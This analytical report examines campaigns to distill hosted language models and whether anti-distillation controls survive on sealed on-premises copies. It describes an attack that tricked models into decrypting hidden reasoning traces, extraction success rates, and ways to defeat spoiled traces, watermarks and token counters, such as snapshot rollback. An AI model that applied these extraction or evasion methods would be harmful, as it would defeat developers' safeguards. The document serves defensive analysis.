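A developer that can see its traffic may notice and stop an attack. Since February 2026, American developers have published accounts of several campaigns to distill their hosted models. These accounts are the best record so far of how much attackers collect from monitored APIs. They contain less about jailbreak search, although one campaign against OpenAI depended on tricking its models into outputting text that should have stayed hidden.

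### Campaigns against Gemini and Claude

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed distillation attempts in February 2026, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Google counted over 100,000 requests in one campaign against Gemini, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

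DeepSeek's share was over 150,000 exchanges. It prompted Claude to solve reasoning problems, grade answers against a marking scheme, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass censorship. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers.

Moonshot generated over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts. The accounts were of different types, which made them harder to connect. Moonshot targeted Claude's coding, data analysis, computer vision and agent skills, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic identified the company by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

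Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The campaign accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The prompts were often harmless on their own. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, a request any customer might make. The request became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic responded with new classifiers, tools for spotting coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on educational users, security researchers and start-ups, the kinds of customer that attackers most often impersonated.

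In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a still larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges. In September it reported on Moonshot again. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. If these came from Moonshot's own customers, as the wording suggests, each would have looked like ordinary use because someone had written it for an ordinary purpose.

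### OpenAI's July campaign and weekly bans

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to get the reasoning traces OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI sends each trace to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. The campaign's operators copied an encrypted trace into a different conversation and asked a model there to decrypt it and write it out, so they didn't have to break the encryption themselves.

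Requests aimed at copying the capabilities of OpenAI's models began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 of them from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and had stopped them all by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up process and closed a route for replaying another user's encrypted trace. It attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't tell whether a single actor was behind the whole campaign.

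OpenAI said in November that, in its wider enforcement, it had acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After confirming a violation, OpenAI removes the whole network of accounts and passes identifying details to other providers. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that the aim is to make distillers collect less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. This is a more modest goal than stopping them, and the number of banned accounts doesn't show how many answers the attackers had already saved.

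### The same volumes on one server

Much of the work in these campaigns went into hiding from the provider, which the recipient of a sealed copy wouldn't need to do. The last column of this table shows how long the same number of exchanges would take on the server assumed earlier, at 10,000 tokens a second and 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Time on one server |
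|---|---|---|---|
| Against Gemini | Over 100,000 | Not given | 6 hours |
| DeepSeek, against Claude | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | 8 hours |
| Moonshot, against Claude (February report) | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | 8 days |
| MiniMax, against Claude | Over 13 million | Not given separately | 30 days |
| Alibaba, against Claude | 28.8 million | Not given | 67 days |
| Moonshot, against Claude (September report) | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 17 hours |
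| Against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 53 minutes |

The true durations could be several times longer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites his figure in its June 2026 paper on distillation by Chinese companies. If all those tokens were output, one server would need six to fifteen months to generate them, and ten servers would need two and a half to seven weeks. Agents take in many more tokens than they produce, so part of the total may be input, which a server processes faster.

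The last row also overstates what the sealed copy's owner could get. The owner would collect 16,000 answers in 53 minutes, but would not get the reasoning traces that the operators wanted if the developer kept those traces inside the TEE.

Hosted services seem to have become harder to distill. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. If the same reduction had applied to the 16 million exchanges in the February report, the attackers would have collected between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The server would take between nine hours and four days to produce that many.

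This before-and-after comparison comes closest to measuring how well monitoring works against distillation. It is seriously weakened by the fact that Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises. If some attackers had learned to look like ordinary customers, their traffic would drop out of the count and the safeguards would appear to have worked.

Some attackers also seem to have moved to other providers. According to anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK, Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not confirmed this. If distillers look for the least guarded route to a good model, better API monitoring would make an unmonitored sealed copy more attractive to them.

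### The government advisory

The US government backed the developers' accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued in September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

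The agencies make three recommendations to American AI companies:

- Detect abnormal prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less.
- Share information with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, so that they can recognise a campaign spread across several services.

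All three depend on somebody outside the customer's building seeing the traffic or having grounds to suspect the customer.

The advisory also contains dates that can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest the agencies compiled the lists carelessly. The advisory's attribution section also gives no logs or account records that an outsider could check.

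### Denials and missing evidence

In July Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. In an April memo, the White House had accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs influence American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

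Some people in the American AI industry, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, have defended distillation. The method is ordinary. CNAS notes that OpenAI sells tools for it and that the Allen Institute used it to develop an open model. The Decoder treated Google's and OpenAI's complaints of data theft with some irony, presumably because AI developers have trained models on other people's writing without asking. These arguments are about whether distillation is wrong and don't help a developer judge whether a customer with a sealed copy could do it.

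Almost all of the evidence comes from the companies making the accusations. Anthropic says it attributed the three February campaigns with high confidence, partly from IP addresses and in some cases with confirmation from other companies, but it hasn't published the underlying records. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence against Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. It also didn't disclose how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

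Both companies have a commercial and political interest in the subject. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and OpenAI used its November post to ask Congress for legislation and stronger export controls, according to 凤凰网.

The totals could be too low because they cover only campaigns that developers detected and chose to disclose. They could also include traffic unrelated to distillation. Proxy services carry many ordinary requests, and according to the joint advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. That would break Anthropic's rules on who may use Claude, but writing software with a model is different from training another model on its answers.

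### What the distillers gained

None of these disclosures shows how much the distilled data improved the models trained on it. Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains didn't come from engineering alone, and Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges can't support either conclusion without evidence of how the companies used them.

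CNAS says a proper test of whether distillation works would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the model's starting point nor its training data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still believes distillation works, because successful companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly spend so much effort on it otherwise. It also cites small experiments by Epoch AI in which distillation improved scores on particular tests.

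CNAS is less persuasive when it compares volumes. It compares the tokens taken from Claude with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and says that each company's share would be larger by "orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as many tokens as R1's dataset, but the actual split was very uneven. DeepSeek had about 1% of the exchanges, or between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than the R1 dataset.

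Tests of the finished models are also inconclusive. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Kimi K3, which, according to the joint advisory, Moonshot trained partly on data from Claude Fable 5. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software weaknesses that OpenAI also used in its distillation study. The comparison model scored 76.2%. The two agencies also tested K3 on attacking a computer network.

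The 44-point gap might mean that distillation transferred little of this skill, or equally that K3 would have scored 10% without distillation. Moonshot may also have used its queries for other things, since Anthropic's list of what Moonshot sought includes coding and vision but not exploiting software. K3's score falls between those of OpenAI's two distilled students after reinforcement learning, 26.2% and 36.0%, but a model trained without any distillation could have scored the same. The network test has the same limitation, because it measures K3's ability but not its source.

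CNAS found other results similarly ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and coding are easier to distill, or because Chinese developers put their limited computing power into skills that customers pay for.

For a developer deciding whether to ship a sealed model, the disclosures are therefore good evidence that capable organisations want this data and will go to great trouble to get it. The developer still needs the controlled experiments to estimate how much those organisations gain from it.

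### Which controls would survive on a sealed copy

**Rate caps** limit each account, so attackers use more accounts. In the July campaign against OpenAI, accounts averaged four extraction requests each over two days. In the ten-day campaign that Anthropic reported in September, they averaged fewer than six requests each per day. A cap low enough to stop either campaign would have made the service useless to honest customers. Caps still help indirectly, because they force attackers to run thousands of accounts at once, and the coordination among those accounts exposes the attackers.

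A usage cap enforced by the developer's servers doesn't apply to an unmonitored sealed copy. The developer could instead build a cap into the sealed software, and the recipient couldn't get around it by opening more accounts.

In most cases where developers described how they detected a campaign, they did so by correlating activity across accounts. CNAS divides the clues into what the prompts ask for, who is asking, where the requests come from on the internet, and how the requester behaves over time. Proxies can disguise the last three quite well, but the prompts still have to reach the model, so the developer can examine what they ask for.

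Nobody outside the customer can see the requests sent to a sealed copy, so the customer has no need to disguise them. If an investigator could see them, the job would be easier in some ways than on a hosted API, because the developer already knows who the customer is and all the suspicious requests are on one machine instead of scattered over 4,000 accounts. Ten thousand variations of the data-analyst prompt would be easy to notice.

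Even on a hosted service, the developer doesn't always see customers' prompts and the model's answers. AWS promises customers of its public cloud, as it does customers of its AI Factories, that it won't share them with the model's developer. CNAS points out that cloud companies have less reason than developers to look for distillation, because they earn money from whichever model customers choose and some also host models from the companies accused of distillation. After the July campaign, OpenAI said its next step was to give its models hosted by partners the same protections as its own tools.

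Bans work on a hosted service if they come quickly or make new accounts expensive. Resellers have adapted to them, and CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller of access to American models, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary business expenses. A ban within two hours sets an attacker back more than one after a month, because the attacker has collected much less before losing the account.

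The nearest equivalents for a sealed copy are refusing a key at the next restart and withholding the next version. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that distillers care a lot about having the latest version and that losing future ones could be a real penalty. But withholding them wouldn't recover anything the customer had already collected.

**Altered answers** lose most of their value on a sealed copy because the developer can't aim them only at distillers, as with the output perturbation described earlier. The joint advisory adds that the Chinese companies already look for such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect. The owner of a sealed copy could test more thoroughly by asking the same question a thousand times and comparing the results.

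**Sharing information between companies** helps when attackers split a campaign between providers. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and with government channels. According to CNAS, companies share more slowly because they are unsure how competition law and a US law restricting disclosure of customers' communications apply. CNAS proposes that they share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts.

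A developer sees no traffic from a sealed copy, so it has none to share with other developers. But it can still use what they share to decide whom to sell to. If Anthropic has linked a company in Singapore to a proxy network, Google would want to know before shipping that company a server. Information sharing therefore loses less of its usefulness than the other controls when a model moves to the customer's building.

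**Contracts** also apply to both kinds of system. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's rules forbid customers to use its models to create training data for competing models, or to score, rank or filter such data. The rules also cover anyone who pays somebody else to do it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). A bank that signed similar terms for a sealed copy would have much more to lose from a lawsuit than an account holder with an invented name. The developer would still have to find out about the breach, and a suspiciously similar model on the market wouldn't prove one by itself, because models can resemble each other for other reasons.

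### Who gets a sealed copy

The campaigns on hosted services relied on accounts that were cheap to open and did not belong to real customers. Someone who buys an eight-GPU server to run a sealed copy has to give a delivery address, sign a contract and pay a large bill, and may have to let the supplier's engineers into the building. These requirements are the best reason to think that sealed copies might be distilled less than models served through APIs, even without monitoring.

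This is also a reason to be careful with the comparison of server times above. The table shows what a recipient could do, but the campaigns were run by outsiders after a developer refused to sell to them or restricted their access. Most banks and ministries that might receive a model have no plans to train a competitor to Gemini.

On-premises use even removes one source of data for attackers. Some attackers buy logs of other people's conversations with a model. Proxy operators could collect such logs, since they can often read the requests they forward. A bank that runs its model in its own building doesn't send its conversations through these proxies.

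Customer vetting has to be the main defence here. Before shipping a copy, a developer could check who owns the customer, where its money comes from, whether it trains its own models, and why it needs the number of servers it has ordered. CNAS recommends that the NSA tell developers about the organisations behind suspicious credentials, which would also help with front companies. In Anthropic's experience, attackers most often exploited the access routes for education, security research and start-ups, which suggests that developers should question a new company that wants an air-gapped model for research more closely than an old insurance firm.

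Vetting customers is less effective at preventing misuse by someone who has broken into an honest customer's systems. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. People had used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The credentials belonged to legitimate customers, so vetting them would have found nothing wrong. An intruder in a bank's network could misuse the bank's appliance in the same way. The bank would want to stop this and might see it in its own logs, if it keeps them.

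A customer can also decide to resell access after the sale. On a fixed-price appliance, the customer has already paid for any idle hours, and there is a ready market for them. The leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has completed over 50,000 transactions, according to CNAS. OpenAI's new rules require services to get permission before passing on direct access to its models. Enforcing a similar rule on a sealed copy would depend on the customer's honesty or on an employee reporting the breach.

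An air gap slows resale but doesn't prevent distillation for a third party, because someone can carry a file of prompts into the building and a file of answers out. At about four bytes per token, the 32 billion tokens from the earlier estimate would take up roughly 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Distillers don't need a quick reply to each prompt unless they are using the model to grade a student model during training.

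Vetting also protects less as the number of customers grows. Suppose each customer has an independent 1% chance per year of distilling the model, reselling access or letting in an intruder who does. The chance that at least one customer does so within a year is 18% with 20 customers and over 99% with 500. One failure may be enough, because the resulting student model can spread without the sealed copy. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distill it from that developer's models.

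## Tests of protections that can be shipped inside the seal

Safety classifiers shipped with a sealed copy mainly protect against jailbreaks. Developers and researchers have also proposed ways to make distillation harder, trace it afterwards or limit how much output a customer can collect. Most tests took place on hosted services or in laboratories, so their results don't apply directly to a server on a customer's premises.

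### Keeping the reasoning trace inside

Even if the developer keeps the reasoning trace in the TEE, a user may persuade the model to write it out. According to The Tribune, both attackers and independent researchers got past earlier protections against this during 2026.

OpenAI tested its newer protections with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. It reports that attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for recovering the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OKdiario adds that the attacks came from six attacker models.

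Some of these protections would be included in a sealed copy. OpenAI trained the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and it runs classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, including anything the model passes to other tools. Other protections are rules in the API. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists restrictions on reusing reasoning across sessions, models and organisations. If a user changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning traces.

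The API needs these rules because customers hold the encrypted trace between requests. A sealed copy could keep the trace in protected memory, so that the customer never holds it, and its own software could enforce the link to the conversation without a connection to the developer. The rules mostly concern reasoning from earlier requests, so the fall from 22.9% to 0.9% is probably the better guide to what training and classifiers achieve by themselves.

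Suppose a recipient wants 800,000 traces of about 6,100 tokens each, as in the set DeepSeek used to train its student models. If every attempt had an independent 22.9% chance of success, the server assumed earlier, which generates 10,000 tokens a second, would need about 25 days. At 0.9%, it would need nearly 21 months. This difference depends on the failures being spread evenly. If one wording in a thousand works almost every time, a recipient who finds it can reuse it for every question and finish in about six days. The operator of a hosted service might notice that wording and block it.

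Attackers may not need the real traces. Zhang and colleagues had to train a special model to reconstruct them from answers and summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed them with an ordinary small model, and followed the student's distillation with reinforcement learning. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model, the students improved about as much as they would have with the full hidden traces. The students had at most three billion weights, so the result may not hold for an attacker who trains a much larger model.

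A sealed product could leave out the summaries as well. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine versions of such output-level defences on a student with seven billion weights, and only removing the reasoning substantially hurt its mathematics. With the reasoning removed, the student scored 31.4% on MATH-500, against a baseline of 67.8%, but its coding didn't suffer.

The mathematics result makes the defence look slightly stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues measured the same student model at 71.2% on these questions before any distillation, so an attacker who saw the score fall to 31.4% would discard the new version and keep the old one. The defence can therefore only stop the attacker from improving the student. Jiang's experiment also gives the developer no reason to expect protection against a customer who wants to copy coding skill.

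### Answers altered to spoil training

Some developers would like to show customers a model's reasoning because it helps them check the answer. They could try to alter the reasoning so that it reads acceptably but makes poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method.

The method uses a proxy, a small model that stands in for whatever student the attacker might train. In advance, the developer works out which slight change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at a task such as mathematics, and saves a second copy with that change. While the teacher writes, both copies score each possible next token. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the ordinary copy does, then training on that token would tend to push a student in the same bad direction. The sampler therefore makes the teacher more likely to choose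 it. The new probability of each token is proportional to

exp(log p / τ + λΔ),

where p is the teacher's own probability, τ is the usual setting for randomness, Δ is the difference between the two proxies' scores (scaled by the size of the change), and λ sets the strength of the defence.

In the earlier example, the teacher continued "Your parcel is" with "delayed" 60% of the time, "late" 30% and "lost" 10%. If τ is 1, and λΔ happens to halve the weight of "delayed", double that of "late" and leave "lost" unchanged, the teacher now writes "late" 60% of the time and "delayed" 30%. This doesn't hurt the customer, because the two words mean the same thing here. In a long calculation, though, some of the tokens that would mislead a student will also mislead the teacher.

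Savani and colleagues found that with their method, the teacher could still get 70% of its answers right while its traces left the student worse than it would have been without distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random harmed the student as much only once the teacher's own score had fallen to 20%. But the method still lowers the teacher's accuracy. In a range of settings that Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues regard as usable (*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026), the student lost about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20%. Javaheri's team doubts that a provider would accept even a 10% drop in the teacher's accuracy.

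These figures assume a passive student, one that trains on every answer equally. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, also tested an adaptive student, which estimates how much each example would improve its performance on the task and gives the useful examples more weight. Many spoiled traces are easy to discount. One low-value trace in the paper begins with a sensible remark about a spaceship's speed and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

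Allouah and colleagues used two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (harder). They also tried a defence of their own that needs less computation, Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with a weaker model's. This makes the teacher less likely to produce tokens that only a strong model would be likely to produce.

| Test | Defence | Teacher's score | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
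|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. Allouah and colleagues treat their estimate of the leak as a lower bound because their adaptive student only reweighted traces it already had, without further queries to the teacher.

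The recipient of a sealed copy can query it as often as they like. Libon and colleagues separate two limits that other studies treat as one, the number of queries and the number of distinct prompts. Someone with more queries than prompts can repeat a question whenever the first answer looks wrong or spoiled. In their experiment on 5,231 GSM8K questions, deleting the repetitive passages raised the student's accuracy well above the figure originally reported for this defence, even with only one answer per question. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the server assumed earlier could answer all 5,231 questions ten times in less than three hours.

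Good prompts are harder to get than queries, and a sealed copy doesn't supply them. This is a real constraint on someone who wants to copy everything a model can do, but much less of one on a bank that wants to copy the model's banking skills, because the bank's staff write suitable prompts all day.

Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a very small student from traces spoiled at three strengths. The spoiling lowered the teacher's own score by 10%, 30% and 86%. It seemed to work immediately after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings scored almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than one trained without distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it left the teacher hardly worth copying or buying.

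The reason seems to be that the two kinds of training have different effects. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct solutions that the student already finds occasionally, so it can do little if the student never finds one. Distillation widens the range of solutions the student tries. In Javaheri's experiments, it raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, even where it did less than reinforcement learning to raise the chance of solving it on the first. A flawed trace can still show the student a new approach, and later training removes the flaws.

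On a customer's own server, it also matters how much a defence slows the model. Making generation 2.9 times slower would stretch the 37-day campaign calculated earlier to about 108 days, but the honest customer would get only about a third of the speed it paid for. *DOGe* (2025) avoids this by retraining the model's output layer in advance, which builds the spoiling into the weights. This suits a sealed copy well because the recipient can't retrain the layer to undo the change. Allouah and colleagues point out that nobody had tested DOGe against an adaptive student when it was proposed.

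Newer methods alter the style of a trace instead. The traces in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) were still bad training data for student models after the program DIPPER paraphrased them. But DIPPER builds on a language model from 2020, and the paper calls this a legacy attack. A recipient worth worrying about has a modern model that can do the rewriting, possibly the sealed one.

Two other proposals depend on having more than one user. In one of them, *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), the provider shows the original reasoning to authorised users and an edited version to everyone else. A sealed copy has only one customer, who is authorised by definition and would see the original. The paper suggests that such defences may have to become part of a wider system of access control and behavioural monitoring, which the provider gives up by sealing the copy.

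*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a method that keeps each user's answers exactly as good as before but links the randomness behind different accounts' answers, so that a distiller who pools many accounts learns less from each. The method would not affect a single recipient with one server. If every sealed copy shared the same hidden source of randomness, it might still reduce what several customers gain by combining the answers they collect, but no test covers that case.

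### Marks that a student inherits

A developer that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened, and a watermark could provide evidence. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's output that someone with a secret key can detect. A student model trained on that output learns to imitate its teacher's choice of words, so it can pick up the pattern too.

Suppose the developer secretly divides the vocabulary into halves and makes the model choose from the first half 55% of the time instead of 50%. No reader would notice. A student model trained on these answers might inherit a fifth of the preference and choose from the first half 51% of the time. In 10,000 words, an unmarked model would choose about 5,000 from that half, with a standard deviation of 50. The student would choose about 5,100, a total that an unmarked model would reach about 2% of the time.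 With 100,000 words, the student's excess would be more than six standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, put such marks into reasoning traces by having a language model rewrite them. They report detecting the marks in student models "with essentially no false alarms". The same kind of rewriting also made the traces worse for training, while the teacher's own performance held steady or improved. Allouah and colleagues also examined this defence and found that it could noticeably lower the quality of the traces, so the reasoning might still be less useful to a customer who reads it.

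A fingerprint gives each customer's copy its own mark. In the example, every customer would get a different secret division of the vocabulary. The seal prevents the recipient from finding the mark in the weights or switching it off. But the developer has many keys to try on a suspicious model. With 500 customers and a sample of only 10,000 words, about 11 innocent customers' fingerprints would match as well as the guilty one's, so the developer would need a longer sample before accusing anybody.

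Fingerprints suit sealed copies better than hosted accounts in one respect, because a fingerprint can be traced to a known customer. This could deter a bank from distilling its copy if it expects the student model to become public.

The mark would not deter a bank that lets only its own staff use the student model, because the developer needs samples of the student's writing to test for the mark. A careful distiller could also have a different model reword the training data, which may weaken the mark. Even a clear match could be innocent, because a customer may publish text that the sealed model wrote, and an unrelated company may collect that text from the web and train on it.

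*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes watermarks and fingerprints as "inherently post hoc". They can show that somebody copied a capability, and perhaps who did it, but only after the student model exists. If its owner has already shared it, a successful lawsuit doesn't retrieve those copies.

### A counter the customer can't wind back

A counter inside the TEE is the closest substitute for a rate cap. The sealed software counts the tokens it produces and stops at a limit the developer sets. Attestation stops the recipient from removing the counter.

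The weak point is that protected memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the software has to save the running total on the recipient's disk. It can encrypt and sign that record so that the recipient can't forge a lower number. But the recipient can copy the file when the total is 20 and put it back when the total reaches 100. The old record is genuine, and nothing in it shows that a newer one exists. Restoring an earlier snapshot of a whole virtual machine has the same effect. The recipient could also start two machines from one record and use the full remaining allowance on each.

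*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) sets out how to close these gaps. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft has low standing because Das is an independent inventor, it expires in March 2027, and the IETF says to cite such papers only as work in progress.

Das's main requirement is that restoring an old state must never bring back an allowance the recipient has already used. A small hardware counter that can only go up is one way to enforce this. Whenever the software saves its total, it advances the counter and writes the new value into the saved record. When it starts again, it compares the two. If the record contains 20 and the counter is at 100, the record is old and the software refuses to run. A remote server could keep the latest value instead, but an air-gapped machine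 couldn't reach it.

In Das's scheme, the model computes an output but releases it only after the software has checked the limit and deducted the amount. If the software released the output first, a recipient could cut the power before the deduction and keep the output without having it counted. Instead of saving the total after every token, the software could deduct a million tokens in advance. It would then save one record every 100 seconds at the speed assumed here, but the recipient would lose whatever remained of the million in a crash.

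The same machinery could handle prepaid permits. The developer would sign a permit for one machine and a fixed number of tokens, and the software would accept it only once. An air-gapped customer that ran out of tokens could bring in a new permit on a memory stick, so the developer would at least learn how fast each customer uses them.

A counter also fails if outputs can bypass it. Das lists debugging facilities, direct transfers between memory and other devices, shared storage and telemetry among the possible routes. Each has to be closed or put through the same check. A counter in ordinary software in front of the model gives much less assurance than one that the hardware enforces, even if both look the same to the customer.

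Das designed these protections for richer outputs, such as logits and internal values, and states that they don't restrict ordinary answers. Someone who may lawfully collect answers can still train on them. A developer could use the same counter for ordinary answers without much extra engineering, but would have to choose a limit.

### How large a budget an honest customer needs

A bank with 5,000 employees who each have 40 exchanges with the model every working day would generate 200,000 exchanges a day, or 50 million in a year of 250 working days. At 2,000 tokens an exchange, one server of the kind assumed earlier could handle that load in about half its running time. A developer that wants the bank's business has to allow at least 50 million exchanges a year.

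| Possible misuse | Exchanges | Share of the bank's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to each question in Libon's experiment | 5,231 | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek's reported campaign against Claude | 150,000 | 0.3% |
| UK AISI's automated jailbreak search | Up to 800,000 | 1.6% |
| A training set the size of DeepSeek's | 800,000 | 1.6% |
| The three campaigns in Anthropic's February report | 16 million | 32% |

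The last of these took about 24,000 accounts on Anthropic's hosted service, as IBTimes UK notes. The bank could match it with a third of one machine's yearly allowance. If its staff used less than two thirds of that allowance, they could keep using the model as usual.

A tighter budget works better for small customers. A law firm with 100 employees and the same habits would need a million exchanges a year, so its budget would rule out the largest campaign but leave room for any one of the others. Cutting the budget doesn't cut the leak in proportion, because an attacker with few queries will choose them more carefully. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026), which deals with small models on local devices, argues that when queries are scarce, their structure becomes critical to how much an attacker can extract.

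A budget on total use protects against wholesale copying by small customers and very little else. It will probably become less useful as customers hand more work to agents that run day and night, because the amount of use customers legitimately need will grow faster than the amount a distiller needs.

A developer could limit jailbreak search more effectively by counting blocked requests instead of all requests. At the false-alarm rate of 0.05% that Anthropic's researchers measured on real traffic, the bank's 200,000 daily exchanges would produce about 100 flags. If the sealed software locked itself after 1,000 flags in a day, the limit would rarely affect the bank. Alongside this normal traffic, an automated search in which half the queries are blocked would reach the limit after about 1,800 queries. An attacker who stopped just short of it every day would need more than 14 months to make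 800,000 queries, instead of under two days.

This would restore something like a ban without anyone monitoring use, though none of the vendors described earlier mentions such a feature. But an intruder or a disgruntled employee could lock a hospital out of its own model by sending it forbidden questions. The feature would also do nothing about distillation, and like any other counter, it would need trusted storage. Otherwise, the recipient could reset the day's flags by restoring yesterday's file.

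### Logs that the customer returns at renewal

The sealed software could also keep a log that only the developer can decrypt. When the licence expired, the customer would hand over the log, and the developer would check it before issuing a new key. The log's size would not be an obstacle, since a month of text from the server assumed earlier would take roughly 100 gigabytes.

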